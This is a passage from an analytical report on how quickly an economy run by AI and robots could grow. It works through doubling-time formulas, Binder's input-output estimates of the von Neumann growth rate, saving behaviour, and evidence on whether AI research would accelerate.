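Money can't remove every delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a new power plant or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, even without waiting for permits. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months, which is close to the fastest anyone has managed.

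A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose equipment earns R times its own price each year, the owners reinvest everything, and new equipment starts work L years after they pay for it. The continuous growth rate r then satisfies

r = R × e^(−rL)

The table below gives the resulting doubling times for a robot that pays for itself in five months and a chip that does so in 300 hours. The calculation holds both prices fixed, so it leaves out the extra cost of building factories quickly.

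| Delay before new equipment starts work | Doubling time for robots | Doubling time for chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 months | 9 days |
| 1 year | 9 months | 3.4 months |
| 2 years | 13 months | 5.6 months |
| 3 years | 16 months | 7.6 months |

With no delay, the doubling time is shorter than the payback time because the first earnings buy more machines, which start earning too. A delay of a year or more greatly reduces the advantage of a chip's higher returns. A chip earns about twelve times as much as a robot of the same price, but with a two-year delay its doubling time is only slightly less than half the robot's.

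An economy could double in 13 months even if its factories take two years to build, by starting many at once. In the robot example, the equipment under construction would be nearly three times the equipment already at work. For chips it would be almost nineteen times, and probably no economy could find enough builders and materials for that, however much money its chips earned.

### How quickly a solar panel returns its energy

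Energy payback time, which is how long a power source must run to return the energy used to make it, avoids the problem of prices. Researchers usually calculate it to judge how much a technology helps the climate. Shulman says the leading solar cells already have payback times of under a year. He cites studies that put the figure at about two-thirds of a year for thin-film panels, which take the least energy to make, in sunny places such as equatorial deserts.

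Building the factories also lengthens this time, as he acknowledges. The studies divide the energy used to build a panel factory among all the panels it will make over five or ten years. But to double panel production next year, we would have to use all the energy for building the new factories now.

If factories account for a tenth of the energy that goes into each panel and last ten years, panels with an energy payback time of eight months could supply enough energy to double the number of panels, and the factories that make them, about every 14 months. If factories account for only a hundredth, doubling takes nine months. Shulman's "under a year" is therefore plausible for energy, but it depends on the factories' share, which he doesn't give.

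### From under a year to one month

To get from there to a one-month doubling, Shulman relies on roughly another tenfold improvement in solar technology. He considers this plausible, noting that panels cost about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s and about $1 now.

That comparison is weak because a panel's price is a poor guide to the energy needed to make it. The price also covers wages, equipment and profit, which can fall even if energy use doesn't. If the energy needed to make a panel had fallen by the same factor as its price, a 1950s panel would have taken over a thousand years to generate the energy used to make it.

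A tenfold saving of energy would also shorten the doubling time by less than a factor of ten, because faster doubling leaves less time to recover the energy spent building each factory. In the example where factories account for a tenth of the energy, the saving would cut the doubling time from 14 months to about three and a half. A one-month doubling time would require roughly a hundredfold saving. If factories account for only a hundredth of the energy, a tenfold saving would cut the doubling time to about six weeks.

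Shulman's best answer is that engineers would stop building for durability. If demand is doubling every few months, nobody needs a factory that lasts ten years or a panel that lasts thirty, and flimsier ones should take less energy to make. Duckweed shows how far this could go in principle, since its leaves are short-lived solar collectors that take little energy to grow and recover that energy within days.

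*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* uses data on what each American industry buys from the others, and allows for cheaper, short-lived equipment and for construction delays. Its central estimate is that the whole economy would double every four to eight months. Even this favourable estimate is several times longer than one month.

Further improvement would come with experience. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that solar panels have become over 200 times cheaper since 1976, while the total installed grew over 100,000-fold. At that rate, another tenfold drop in price would take about 150 times as many panels, or about seven more doublings. A one-month doubling time would therefore come late in the expansion, if at all.

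Davidson and Hadshar apply the same reasoning to robots. From past cost trends in many industries, they estimate that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Starting from a doubling time of one year, this gives the following path to a doubling time of under a month:

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Total expansion before robots double in under a month | Time taken |
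|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16-fold | 2 years |
| 3 | 4,000-fold | 6 years |
| 5 | 1,000,000-fold | 9 years |

The middle case matches the rate for the economy as a whole. But industry could run out of energy just before it reached a one-month doubling time. By Shulman's figures, sunlight would allow energy use to grow about a thousandfold, or ten doublings. In the middle case, ten doublings would shorten the doubling time from a year to about five weeks.

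Nobody knows whether costs would keep falling so regularly. When Davidson and Hadshar extend the most favourable trend to the largest number of robots they think the Earth could support, the number of robots doubles in less than a second. No physical factory could do that, so the trend must stop at some point, but their method can't show where. They also warn that a single type of equipment with slower progress could hold back all the others, and chip factories are an obvious candidate.

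The case for an initial doubling time of about a year is much stronger than the case for one month. Several rough methods point to about a year, although they share assumptions about robots that don't exist yet. A doubling time of one month depends on improvements that nobody has made, and these would have to reach every essential kind of equipment.

### Timing a production chain

A direct test would measure how long a production chain takes to reproduce its own equipment. The chain would have to include the suppliers of parts, materials and power, as well as the final factory. The measurement would run from when the builders ordered the first machine for the second chain until that chain matched the output of the first. The test would have to count anything bought from outside the chain separately, because the ordinary economy could have done the slow parts of the production.

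Smaller measurements could come much sooner. The owner of a robot factory where robots do all the assembly could calculate how many months of output it would take to equip a second factory. ASML and TSMC could report how long they need to double their capacity when customers will pay almost any price. If doubling still takes them several years after robots have replaced their human workers, doing it in months will require new ways of making chips, however quickly each chip pays for itself.

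## The fastest growth that today's production methods would allow

No one has measured how long a whole production chain takes to copy itself, but government statistics record most of the inputs it would need. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving who trained as a physicist, uses these statistics to calculate how fast the American economy could grow if machines did all the work and production methods otherwise stayed the same. Binder finds that the economy could double in about a year if it reinvested all its output, and in about two years if people consumed a large part of that output.

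His calculation requires slightly less than full automation. Machines have to take over manufacturing, construction, mining and power supply. It hardly matters whether they can also replace doctors or babysitters, because building more factories doesn't require those services.

### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. It uses a table that statisticians compile by asking businesses what they buy and from which industries. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the ore, electricity and machining that go into each dollar's worth of aluminium. In his AI Frontiers essay, Binder reports that Leontief used such tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was off by a couple of percentage points.

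The tables show what each industry uses up. Other statistics show how much equipment and how many buildings it needs, and how fast these wear out. If nothing goes to consumers, every product has to satisfy this balance:

output = amount that industries use up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital stock

For many industries at once, the same equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials and services an industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace each year, and B the equipment it must have in place. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find g, the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together. Economists call g the von Neumann growth rate. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain that rate.

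The entries are in dollars, but the growth rate doesn't depend on prices. If steel cost twice as much, every entry for steel would change, but making a machine would still take the same amount of steel.

### A worked example with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel, with robots included among the machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

| For each dollar of yearly output | Machine industry | Steel industry |
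|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Machines in place | $1.00 | $2.00 |

If the machine industry produces $100 billion a year, it uses $40 billion of steel. The steel industry also uses 20% of its own output, so its total output S, in billions of dollars, must satisfy S = 40 + 0.2 × S, which gives S = 50.

Each industry needs $100 billion of machines to produce these amounts. Of the $200 billion total, $20 billion wears out each year. Replacing these machines leaves $80 billion of new machines a year for expansion, so the stock grows at a continuous rate of 80/200, or 0.40 a year, and doubles every 1.7 years.

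The economy can grow this fast only if it produces half as much steel as machines, by value. If it starts with too few steel mills, it has to build more first.

### The result for the American economy

Binder does the same calculation for 398 industries, using tables for 2017, the most recent year with this much detail. He counts about $27 trillion of private equipment and buildings and adds $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power utilities that private firms depend on. He assumes no new technology except the AI and robots that replace workers.

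Many plants stand idle at night and at weekends, so the growth rate depends on how long machines run. The "emergency" case in the table below uses a US Census Bureau survey of how much plants could produce in an emergency, working around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance. The upper limit is every machine running all 168 hours of the week, and Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two. Harder use may wear machines out faster, which he estimates would lower the emergency growth rate by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

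Replacing workers needs little capital. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot working nearly all the time does the physical work of about four employees. On Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, a $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, does the thinking of about 130 employees. Replacing a factory worker paid $70,000 a year therefore takes about $11,000 of equipment.

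Each row of the table adds one more obstacle to those above it. The rates are continuous.

| Included in the calculation | Machines used as today | Emergency | Every hour of the week | Doubling time, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
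| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

For mining and energy, Binder doubles the capital that mines and oil and gas wells need. This is a modest adjustment, since by his figures an economy running entirely on solar power and batteries would grow considerably more slowly.

Other rich countries give similar results. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 OECD members, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he considers unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. The rate for the United States is also 0.54 in these tables, compared with 0.61 in the detailed ones. The result therefore isn't peculiar to American industry, although all these countries use broadly similar production methods.

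### Why the rate is higher than 28%

The one-sector formula earlier in the report gave a maximum growth rate of about 28% a year, or 24% with Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for American capital and output. Binder's free-labour rate of 0.61 is more than twice either figure, even with machines used as they are today. His rate is higher mainly because his economy stops making most of what the American economy makes now.

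| Industry | Share of output today | Share at the fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | almost none | 1.4% |
| Data centres for AI | not separately counted | 0.5% |

Housing can make the one-sector formula understate the maximum growth rate. Suppose the two-industry economy also owns $200 billion of homes, which yield $20 billion of rent and lose 2% of their value to wear each year. Its yearly output is now $120 billion and its capital is $400 billion, of which $24 billion wears out each year. The one-sector formula gives a maximum of 120/400 − 24/400, or 24%. But homes don't help to make machines or steel, so the other two industries can still grow at 40% if nobody builds more homes.

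The American totals fit this explanation. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures imply 29 cents of output a year per dollar of capital. Binder counts only about half as much capital, so the same GDP gives 59 cents. Homes probably account for much of the gap. Longer running hours explain the further rise from 61 to 85 cents.

His rate therefore applies to an economy of mines, mills and factories. It would apply to the whole economy only once these industries had grown to dominate it.

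### How construction delays slow growth

The delay formula from the previous section also applies here. With a wait of L years before new machines start work, the economy has to make e^(gL) times as many of them as it would with no delay. In the two-industry example, the $80 billion left for expansion now has to satisfy

80 = 200 × g × e^(gL)

A delay of six months lowers the growth rate from 0.40 to 0.34, a delay of one year lowers it to 0.30, and a delay of two years lowers it to 0.25.

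Binder solves this for all his industries at once, with separate delays for buildings and for everything else. In the main results he assumes six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The six-month delay corresponds to a construction time of about a year, because builders use materials gradually, so the average wait before materials become useful is about half the construction time.

If delays were much longer, with an average wait of two years for buildings (about four years of construction) and half a year for equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 per year. The economy would still double every year and a half, before allowing for costlier mining or any consumption.

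### How much of the output people would consume

To estimate saving, Binder uses a standard formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

growth = (r − ρ) / η

Here r is the return on investment, which equals the von Neumann growth rate when machines do all the work. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less people care about the future than the present, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, and a 2018 survey of more than 200 economists found an average of 1.35.

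A ρ of 10% a year and an η of 1.5 closely reproduce Binder's results. With these values, the 0.59 for an economy with construction delays becomes (0.59 − 0.10) / 1.5, or about 0.33.

Growth of 0.32 would require much more saving than today, because the economy would have to reinvest about 54% of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. The next table applies other reinvestment shares to the same economy, assuming for simplicity that consumer goods need as much capital as investment goods.

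| Share of net output reinvested | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.2 years |
| 54% | 38% | 2.2 years |
| 44% | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 25% | 16% | 4.7 years |
| 10% | 6% | 12 years |

Growth would be explosive only if people reinvested at least 44% of output. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital, so their net saving is far below 44%. In his AI Frontiers essay, Binder writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. With the construction delays and mining costs in his main case, it would double about every 28 months.

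Returns of 59% a year would encourage saving, but economists estimated η from decisions at ordinary interest rates, and nobody knows how people would respond to rates that high. Saving would also depend on who owned the machines. If a few people owned most of them, even lavish spending might use up only a small part of their income.

Binder puts more weight on competition. If two countries start with the same output and could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half, the other will be producing more than twice as much after two years. A company or government that wants to keep up therefore can't consume much. This argument is strong when applied to rival states that fear each other, but weaker for countries that trust each other or agree to limit the race.

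Some readers doubted that anyone would want so much output. On the LessWrong copy of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another replied that arms races and projects to remake the world have no natural limit. The first reader accepted that these could drive such growth but considered them special scenarios, not a normal extension of today's economy. This is a fair objection to treating the von Neumann growth rate as a forecast, since the rate shows how fast the machines could multiply if their owners wanted them to.

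### The price of robots and computing

Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000, much less than the $100,000 in the previous section's payback calculations or the low hundreds of thousands of dollars that humanoid robots cost today. He therefore repeats the calculation with robots and computing ten times as expensive. The emergency rate drops from 0.79 to 0.46, so the economy takes a year and a half to double instead of ten or eleven months. Binder says in his AI Frontiers essay that a tenfold increase in these costs wouldn't significantly affect growth, but a drop of about 40% is significant.

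Together with the other obstacles, it could keep growth below the explosive threshold. If construction delays and costlier mining reduced the 0.46 in the same proportion as they reduce the main result, it would fall to about 0.34, and growth calculated with the saving formula would drop to roughly 18% a year.

Computing could cost even more than that, because Carlsmith's range for the computing needed to match the brain extends to a hundred times his central estimate. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, but he expects those costs to fall quickly. Few firms would replace their workers at such prices, so the cost of computing affects when automation happens as well as how fast the economy then grows.

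### What better use of existing methods could add

Firms chose today's production methods when workers were expensive and had to be on site. If machines did the work, other methods would be cheaper. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Binder estimates how much faster the economy could grow if firms changed methods without inventing new ones.

The change he trusts most is to stop building and paying for things that only human workers need, such as offices, payroll systems and drivers' cabs. With a separate construction delay for each industry, this alone raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88, or a doubling time of nine and a half months. He then considers three less certain changes:

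- Every factory could adopt some of the methods of the best ones. Within a typical industry, a plant near the top gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could close a third of the gap.
- Manufacturers could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner.
- Firms could use more robot workers and less specialised equipment, because a robot worker would cost only about 8% of today's wage.

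All four together raise the rate to 1.28, which means doubling every six and a half months.

Returning to older production methods would also raise the growth rate. If labour is treated as free, the von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because industry replaced workers with machines and each dollar of output now needs more capital. That made sense when workers were expensive, but robots could go back to the older methods. For each product he can compare, Binder's model uses the cheapest method from five different years between 1947 and 2017. With this change and the first three, the rate reaches about 1.7 to 1.8.

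These estimates are much less certain than the annual doubling. Only 97 of the 398 industries are similar enough to compare with earlier decades. The estimate for extra robot workers extrapolates from small wage changes to a fall in labour costs of over 90%, and Binder warns against taking it too seriously. Still, being able to choose between methods can only raise the maximum growth rate, so keeping the 2017 methods makes the Part 1 result conservative in this respect.

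### Missing capital and scarce equipment

Binder's capital figures cover equipment, buildings and public infrastructure. Inventories, intangible capital such as software and product designs, and land don't appear in them.

Inventories would reduce growth somewhat. If they added 10% to the capital in the two-industry example, its growth rate would fall from 0.40 to 0.36. Part 3 accounts for some of this by including the time materials spend in transit and production, and its growth rates remain close to the earlier ones. Software and designs should matter less, because any number of factories can use the same copy. Land would probably matter little for the first few doublings.

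Averaging within industries is a bigger worry. A broad category such as machinery includes some equipment that is easy to make and some that is very hard to make. The more detailed American tables give higher growth rates (0.54 with 45 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398), so averaging seems on balance to make the estimate too low. But averaging could also hide a small, essential industry that can't expand quickly.

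Advanced chips are the most likely example. A reader of the LessWrong copy suggested that they could be the main obstacle to doubling every year, since they are complex to make and have long lead times. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, and that the economy could compensate for long lead times by building a bigger chip industry.

In an economy that has already settled into fast growth, at a rate of 0.59, a four-year delay has much the same effect as making chips 10.6 times as expensive. This supports Binder, because it is close to the tenfold cost he tested. But the first few years are different, because ASML can't have started four years earlier to offset a four-year delay in supplying lithography machines. Binder acknowledged that his broad categories might hide such a bottleneck. Rerunning the model with chip-making equipment separated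 from other machinery could check this.

### How long would the change of industries take?

The American economy makes too few machines and metals to start growing at its maximum rate. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder models how it could reach that rate without anyone's standard of living falling.

He begins with a simple calculation. Suppose investors put a share f of GDP into automated factories every year, and the factories reinvest all their output and grow at rate g. If it takes k years' worth of GDP to build factories that produce as much as the whole economy does today, they reach that size after

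t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f)

Total output doubles in about five years if investors put in 13% of GDP, about what Americans now spend on buildings and equipment, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. Starting with less money causes only a modest delay because the factories soon pay for most of their own growth.

The full model optimizes investment in each of 71 industries. Machinery and metals can double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take longest to double because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Binder therefore uses them to measure the growth of the whole economy.

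| Share of GDP invested | Average construction delay | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 30% | half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | more than 3.3 years |

The shares here include replacement of worn-out capital. In the second row, utilities grow by about 17% a year during the first doubling, and their growth passes 30% a year only during the second. China has come close to the first rate, with electricity production growing by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007, according to the forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*. If people kept investing 30% of GDP, which Binder says is near today's rate, growth would be below the explosive threshold even during the second doubling.

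Tearing down existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most. People still use most of them, and much of the rest is housing and shops that wouldn't help build factories.

The model optimistically assumes that investors choose the best path from the start and that capable robots are already available. In the model, more than 20 million robots are at work by about the fourth year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. At that pace, yearly production would take about five years to reach 20 million. But the economy would probably start building more robots and machines before full automation arrived, which would shorten the transition.

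### Other evidence for doubling in about a year

Davidson and Hadshar's similar estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* depends on a guess about better management and leaves out the capital of mines, railways and power companies. Binder includes that capital and gets a doubling time of about a year without assuming better management. His calculation is therefore better evidence for the first doublings after the economy has changed its mix of industries. *The Industrial Explosion* is more informative about what might happen later, because it estimates how much experience would speed up robot production, an effect that Part 1 leaves out.

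Growth theory also gives some support to Binder's claim that explosive growth doesn't require new ideas. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. Their finding can't confirm Binder's numbers, but a commenter on Part 3 offers a rough check on them. He had separately estimated that a machine shop with human workers could reproduce its own equipment in about a year. He then reduced the estimate to five weeks, mostly by making everything five times smaller, because small machines can work faster.

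Binder's study is a series of blog posts that have not been peer reviewed, and no one seems to have published an independent recalculation. He wrote the technical appendices with heavy help from AI and says they are less polished than the main text. In May 2026 he corrected his figures for robots and computing, which moderately lowered the growth rates. The underlying statistics are public, so other researchers could repeat the calculation and test its weakest assumptions.

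A reader who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is right about the date of full automation, and the tables can't predict how much building governments will allow. But they do bear on the objection that a complex industrial economy would need decades to copy itself. Once machines can do the work, existing methods could double physical output every one to two years if people reinvest about half of it or more and robots are reasonably cheap.

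Doubling every four to eight months requires stronger assumptions, but it might still be possible without new inventions if cheap, short-lived machines and older production methods work as well as Binder estimates. He doesn't think existing methods would allow much faster growth, so the monthly doubling that Carl Shulman suggests would need better technology.

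## Whether more intelligence brings ever smaller gains

Machines cleverer than people might invent the technology needed for monthly doubling, but in the 80,000 Hours interview with Carl Shulman, Rob Wiblin doubted that extra intelligence would help that much. For example, he said that even a brain a hundred times the size of a human's might forecast the distant future badly.

People who say that intelligence has diminishing returns can mean different things. Some mean that certain problems stay hard however clever the solver is. Others mean that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Still others mean that ideas achieve little without enough machines and materials to carry them out. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and they have different consequences for growth.

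### Weather, chess and Go

Shulman accepts Wiblin's point for weather forecasting. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny error in today's measurements grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. If errors double every D days, the measurements start with an error e, and the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches E, then

forecast range = D × log₂(E / e)

Halving the starting error extends a forecast only by the time errors take to double, no matter how good the forecast already was. Suppose errors double every two days and forecasters can predict ten days ahead. They would need measurements 32 times as accurate to predict 20 days ahead, and over 30 million times as accurate to predict 60 days ahead.

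Shulman guesses that an economy a trillion times larger could add perhaps a week to local forecasts. He gives no source, but arithmetic makes the guess plausible. A weather model divides the air into boxes. Halving the boxes' length, width and height, along with the time step, takes 16 times as much computation. A trillionfold increase in computation allows about ten such halvings, which would add a week if errors doubled every 17 hours.

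A cleverer forecaster gains little here because forecasters lack information about the present state of the air. Chess players, by contrast, can see the whole board, so better thinking leads to better moves. Shulman says that chess and Go programs kept improving after they overtook the best human players. He adds that a larger, better-trained program can play as well as a smaller one while examining fewer positions.

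Most work in an economy doesn't depend on long forecasts. An engineer who designs a bridge needs to know how strong the wind can get, not which day it will blow. Some planning problems are hard for a different reason, which is that the number of possibilities grows very quickly as the problem gets larger. *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), notes that extra computing does little for a famous class of these problems, but that people often solve them well enough with approximations.

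Shulman also notes that university graduates earn about twice as much as people with only some high school education, and people with graduate degrees about four times as much. He finds it plausible that a million years of education would raise wages to 4 to 16 times those of a typical graduate degree holder, but he doesn't think it would multiply wages by 10,000. This is weak evidence, since people who stay in education also differ in other ways from those who leave. Even a sixteenfold gain would be a steeply diminishing return on some 50,000 times as much education.

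A company could measure how much extra intelligence is worth by training a series of ever larger models for a job that AI already does better than any person, and recording how much more valuable the work becomes with each doubling of training. It might measure that value by the share of a factory's chips that work, or the share of new drugs that pass their trials. Test scores wouldn't be enough, because a higher score may not be worth any money. The results would probably differ a lot between jobs.

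### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues asked this question in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They estimated that keeping up this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, as Genewein and colleagues report. This means progress per researcher halved about every ten years over roughly four decades.

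Economists describe this with an equation for the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = c × S^a × A^(−b)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder research becomes as technology advances. If b is 1, doubling A halves its growth rate if effort stays the same.

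With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows whenever b is above zero. AI could change this by making research effort grow with technology. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, then S doubles when A doubles. When S grows in step with A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(a − b), and each doubling of A multiplies it by

2^(a − b)

Progress speeds up if a/b is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.8. Each doubling of technology then raises its growth rate by 15%, and after ten doublings technology grows four times as fast as it did at the start. If b is 1.2 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%, and after ten doublings technology grows a quarter as fast.

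The ratio a/b is the returns to research, and history provides a way to estimate it. When technology grows at a steady rate, the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty, so

a/b = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

Chip density doubled about every two years while research effort doubled about every ten, so a/b for chips is about 5. Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet progress in them would have accelerated if research effort had kept pace with chip density. Growing difficulty shows only that b is above zero, while whether progress fades depends on how b compares with a.

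### Estimates of the returns to AI research

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several estimates for software and adds a new one for AI. The table below compares them with estimates for chips and the whole American economy. The last column holds if a is 1 and research effort grows in step with technology.

| Field | Returns to research (a/b) | Range | Growth rate after technology doubles |
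|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.32 | not given | 0.23 times |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.87 times |
| AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.05 times |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.15 times |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.4 times |
| Chip density | about 5 | not given | 1.7 times |

The estimates for software lie on both sides of 1, and most of the ranges include 1. The data therefore can't yet show whether AI research would accelerate if the number of chips stayed fixed.

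Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, also thinks the usual equation is incomplete, because it treats many weak researchers as equal to one excellent one. Under that assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much research a given amount of computing can do on tasks that AI already handles. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

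Without more chips or human researchers, acceleration requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

By Tadepalli's central estimate, AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the research staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. The estimate for capability is much higher, at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. It relies on tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of task AI can complete half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the mix of long and short tasks in METR's tests that each doubling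 automates about 60% of the work left to people.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and AI progress accelerated in 49% of them. Tadepalli points out that this figure is not the probability of acceleration, because it depends on how widely the inputs vary. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations.

The capability figure looks too high. It implies that better software alone would reduce the share of AI research that needs people by about 69% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation at 1.7% a year for American business and 4.2% for the computer industry. AI research may be unusually easy to automate, but METR can only time tasks that have a clear end, and much research has none. If capability improves several times more slowly than Tadepalli estimates, capability could be the tighter limit.

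Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary even more, from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest comes from researchers who retrained old AI designs with and without particular improvements. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all but 2.6-fold of it came from changes that help more when models are trained with more computing power. If the number of chips stopped growing, most of that progress might stop too, and the returns to research would be only about 0.1.

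In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest a more hopeful reading, in which companies may have found methods suited to large models because they were building ever larger ones. With a fixed number of chips, they would have reason to look for other methods, but past data can't show how many they would find.

### How much does a better AI speed up research?

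Cunningham and colleagues approach the threshold differently. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They assume returns to research of 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

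Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A gain of 9% a point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% a point.

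The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the returns to research. If the returns are 1.89, the table's figure for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, and a 9% gain would be enough. If they are 0.83, the figure for chess, it rises to about 19%. AI research probably wasn't sustaining its own acceleration in 2026, but the margin is small enough that better data could reverse this conclusion.

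The gain from each added point of intelligence is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Such heavy use doesn't prove that the gains are large, but it suggests they are, because companies short of chips have little reason to waste them.

AI research could speed up without making the economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to do best at work that is easy to check, such as making programs run faster. If half of a system's computing goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one it can't, even eliminating the first half only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would be fast at first and then slow down. AI might also become much better at writing algorithms without becoming much better at running a factory.

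### Does research need more computing power?

AI researchers, human or artificial, also need computing power for experiments. If experiments are essential, a million extra AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily extra researchers can make up for limited computing power. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

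Whitfill and Wu examined how much more computing companies buy per researcher as it becomes cheaper relative to wages. A large increase suggests that computing and researchers can easily replace each other. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

They then repeated the calculation with the number of large experiments instead of the amount of computing, and the elasticity dropped to about zero. An example shows how the same data can give both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company gives each researcher a hundred times as much of it. Computing seems to replace researchers easily. But suppose the company's models have also grown so much that each useful experiment takes a hundred times as much computing. An experiment now costs ten times as much relative to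 wages, yet each researcher still runs the same number, so by this measure experiments and researchers can't replace each other.

The choice between these measures affects whether AI research can accelerate on a fixed number of chips. If researchers can replace computing, a/b above 1 is enough for it to accelerate. If they can't, the supply of AI researchers eventually stops mattering, and progress accelerates only if b is negative, meaning that discoveries make further discoveries easier. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative b fairly implausible.

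Their data are too weak to distinguish between the two. They didn't know how much computing most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development computing on experiments in 2024 and 10% on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could if the ratio changed as the companies grew.

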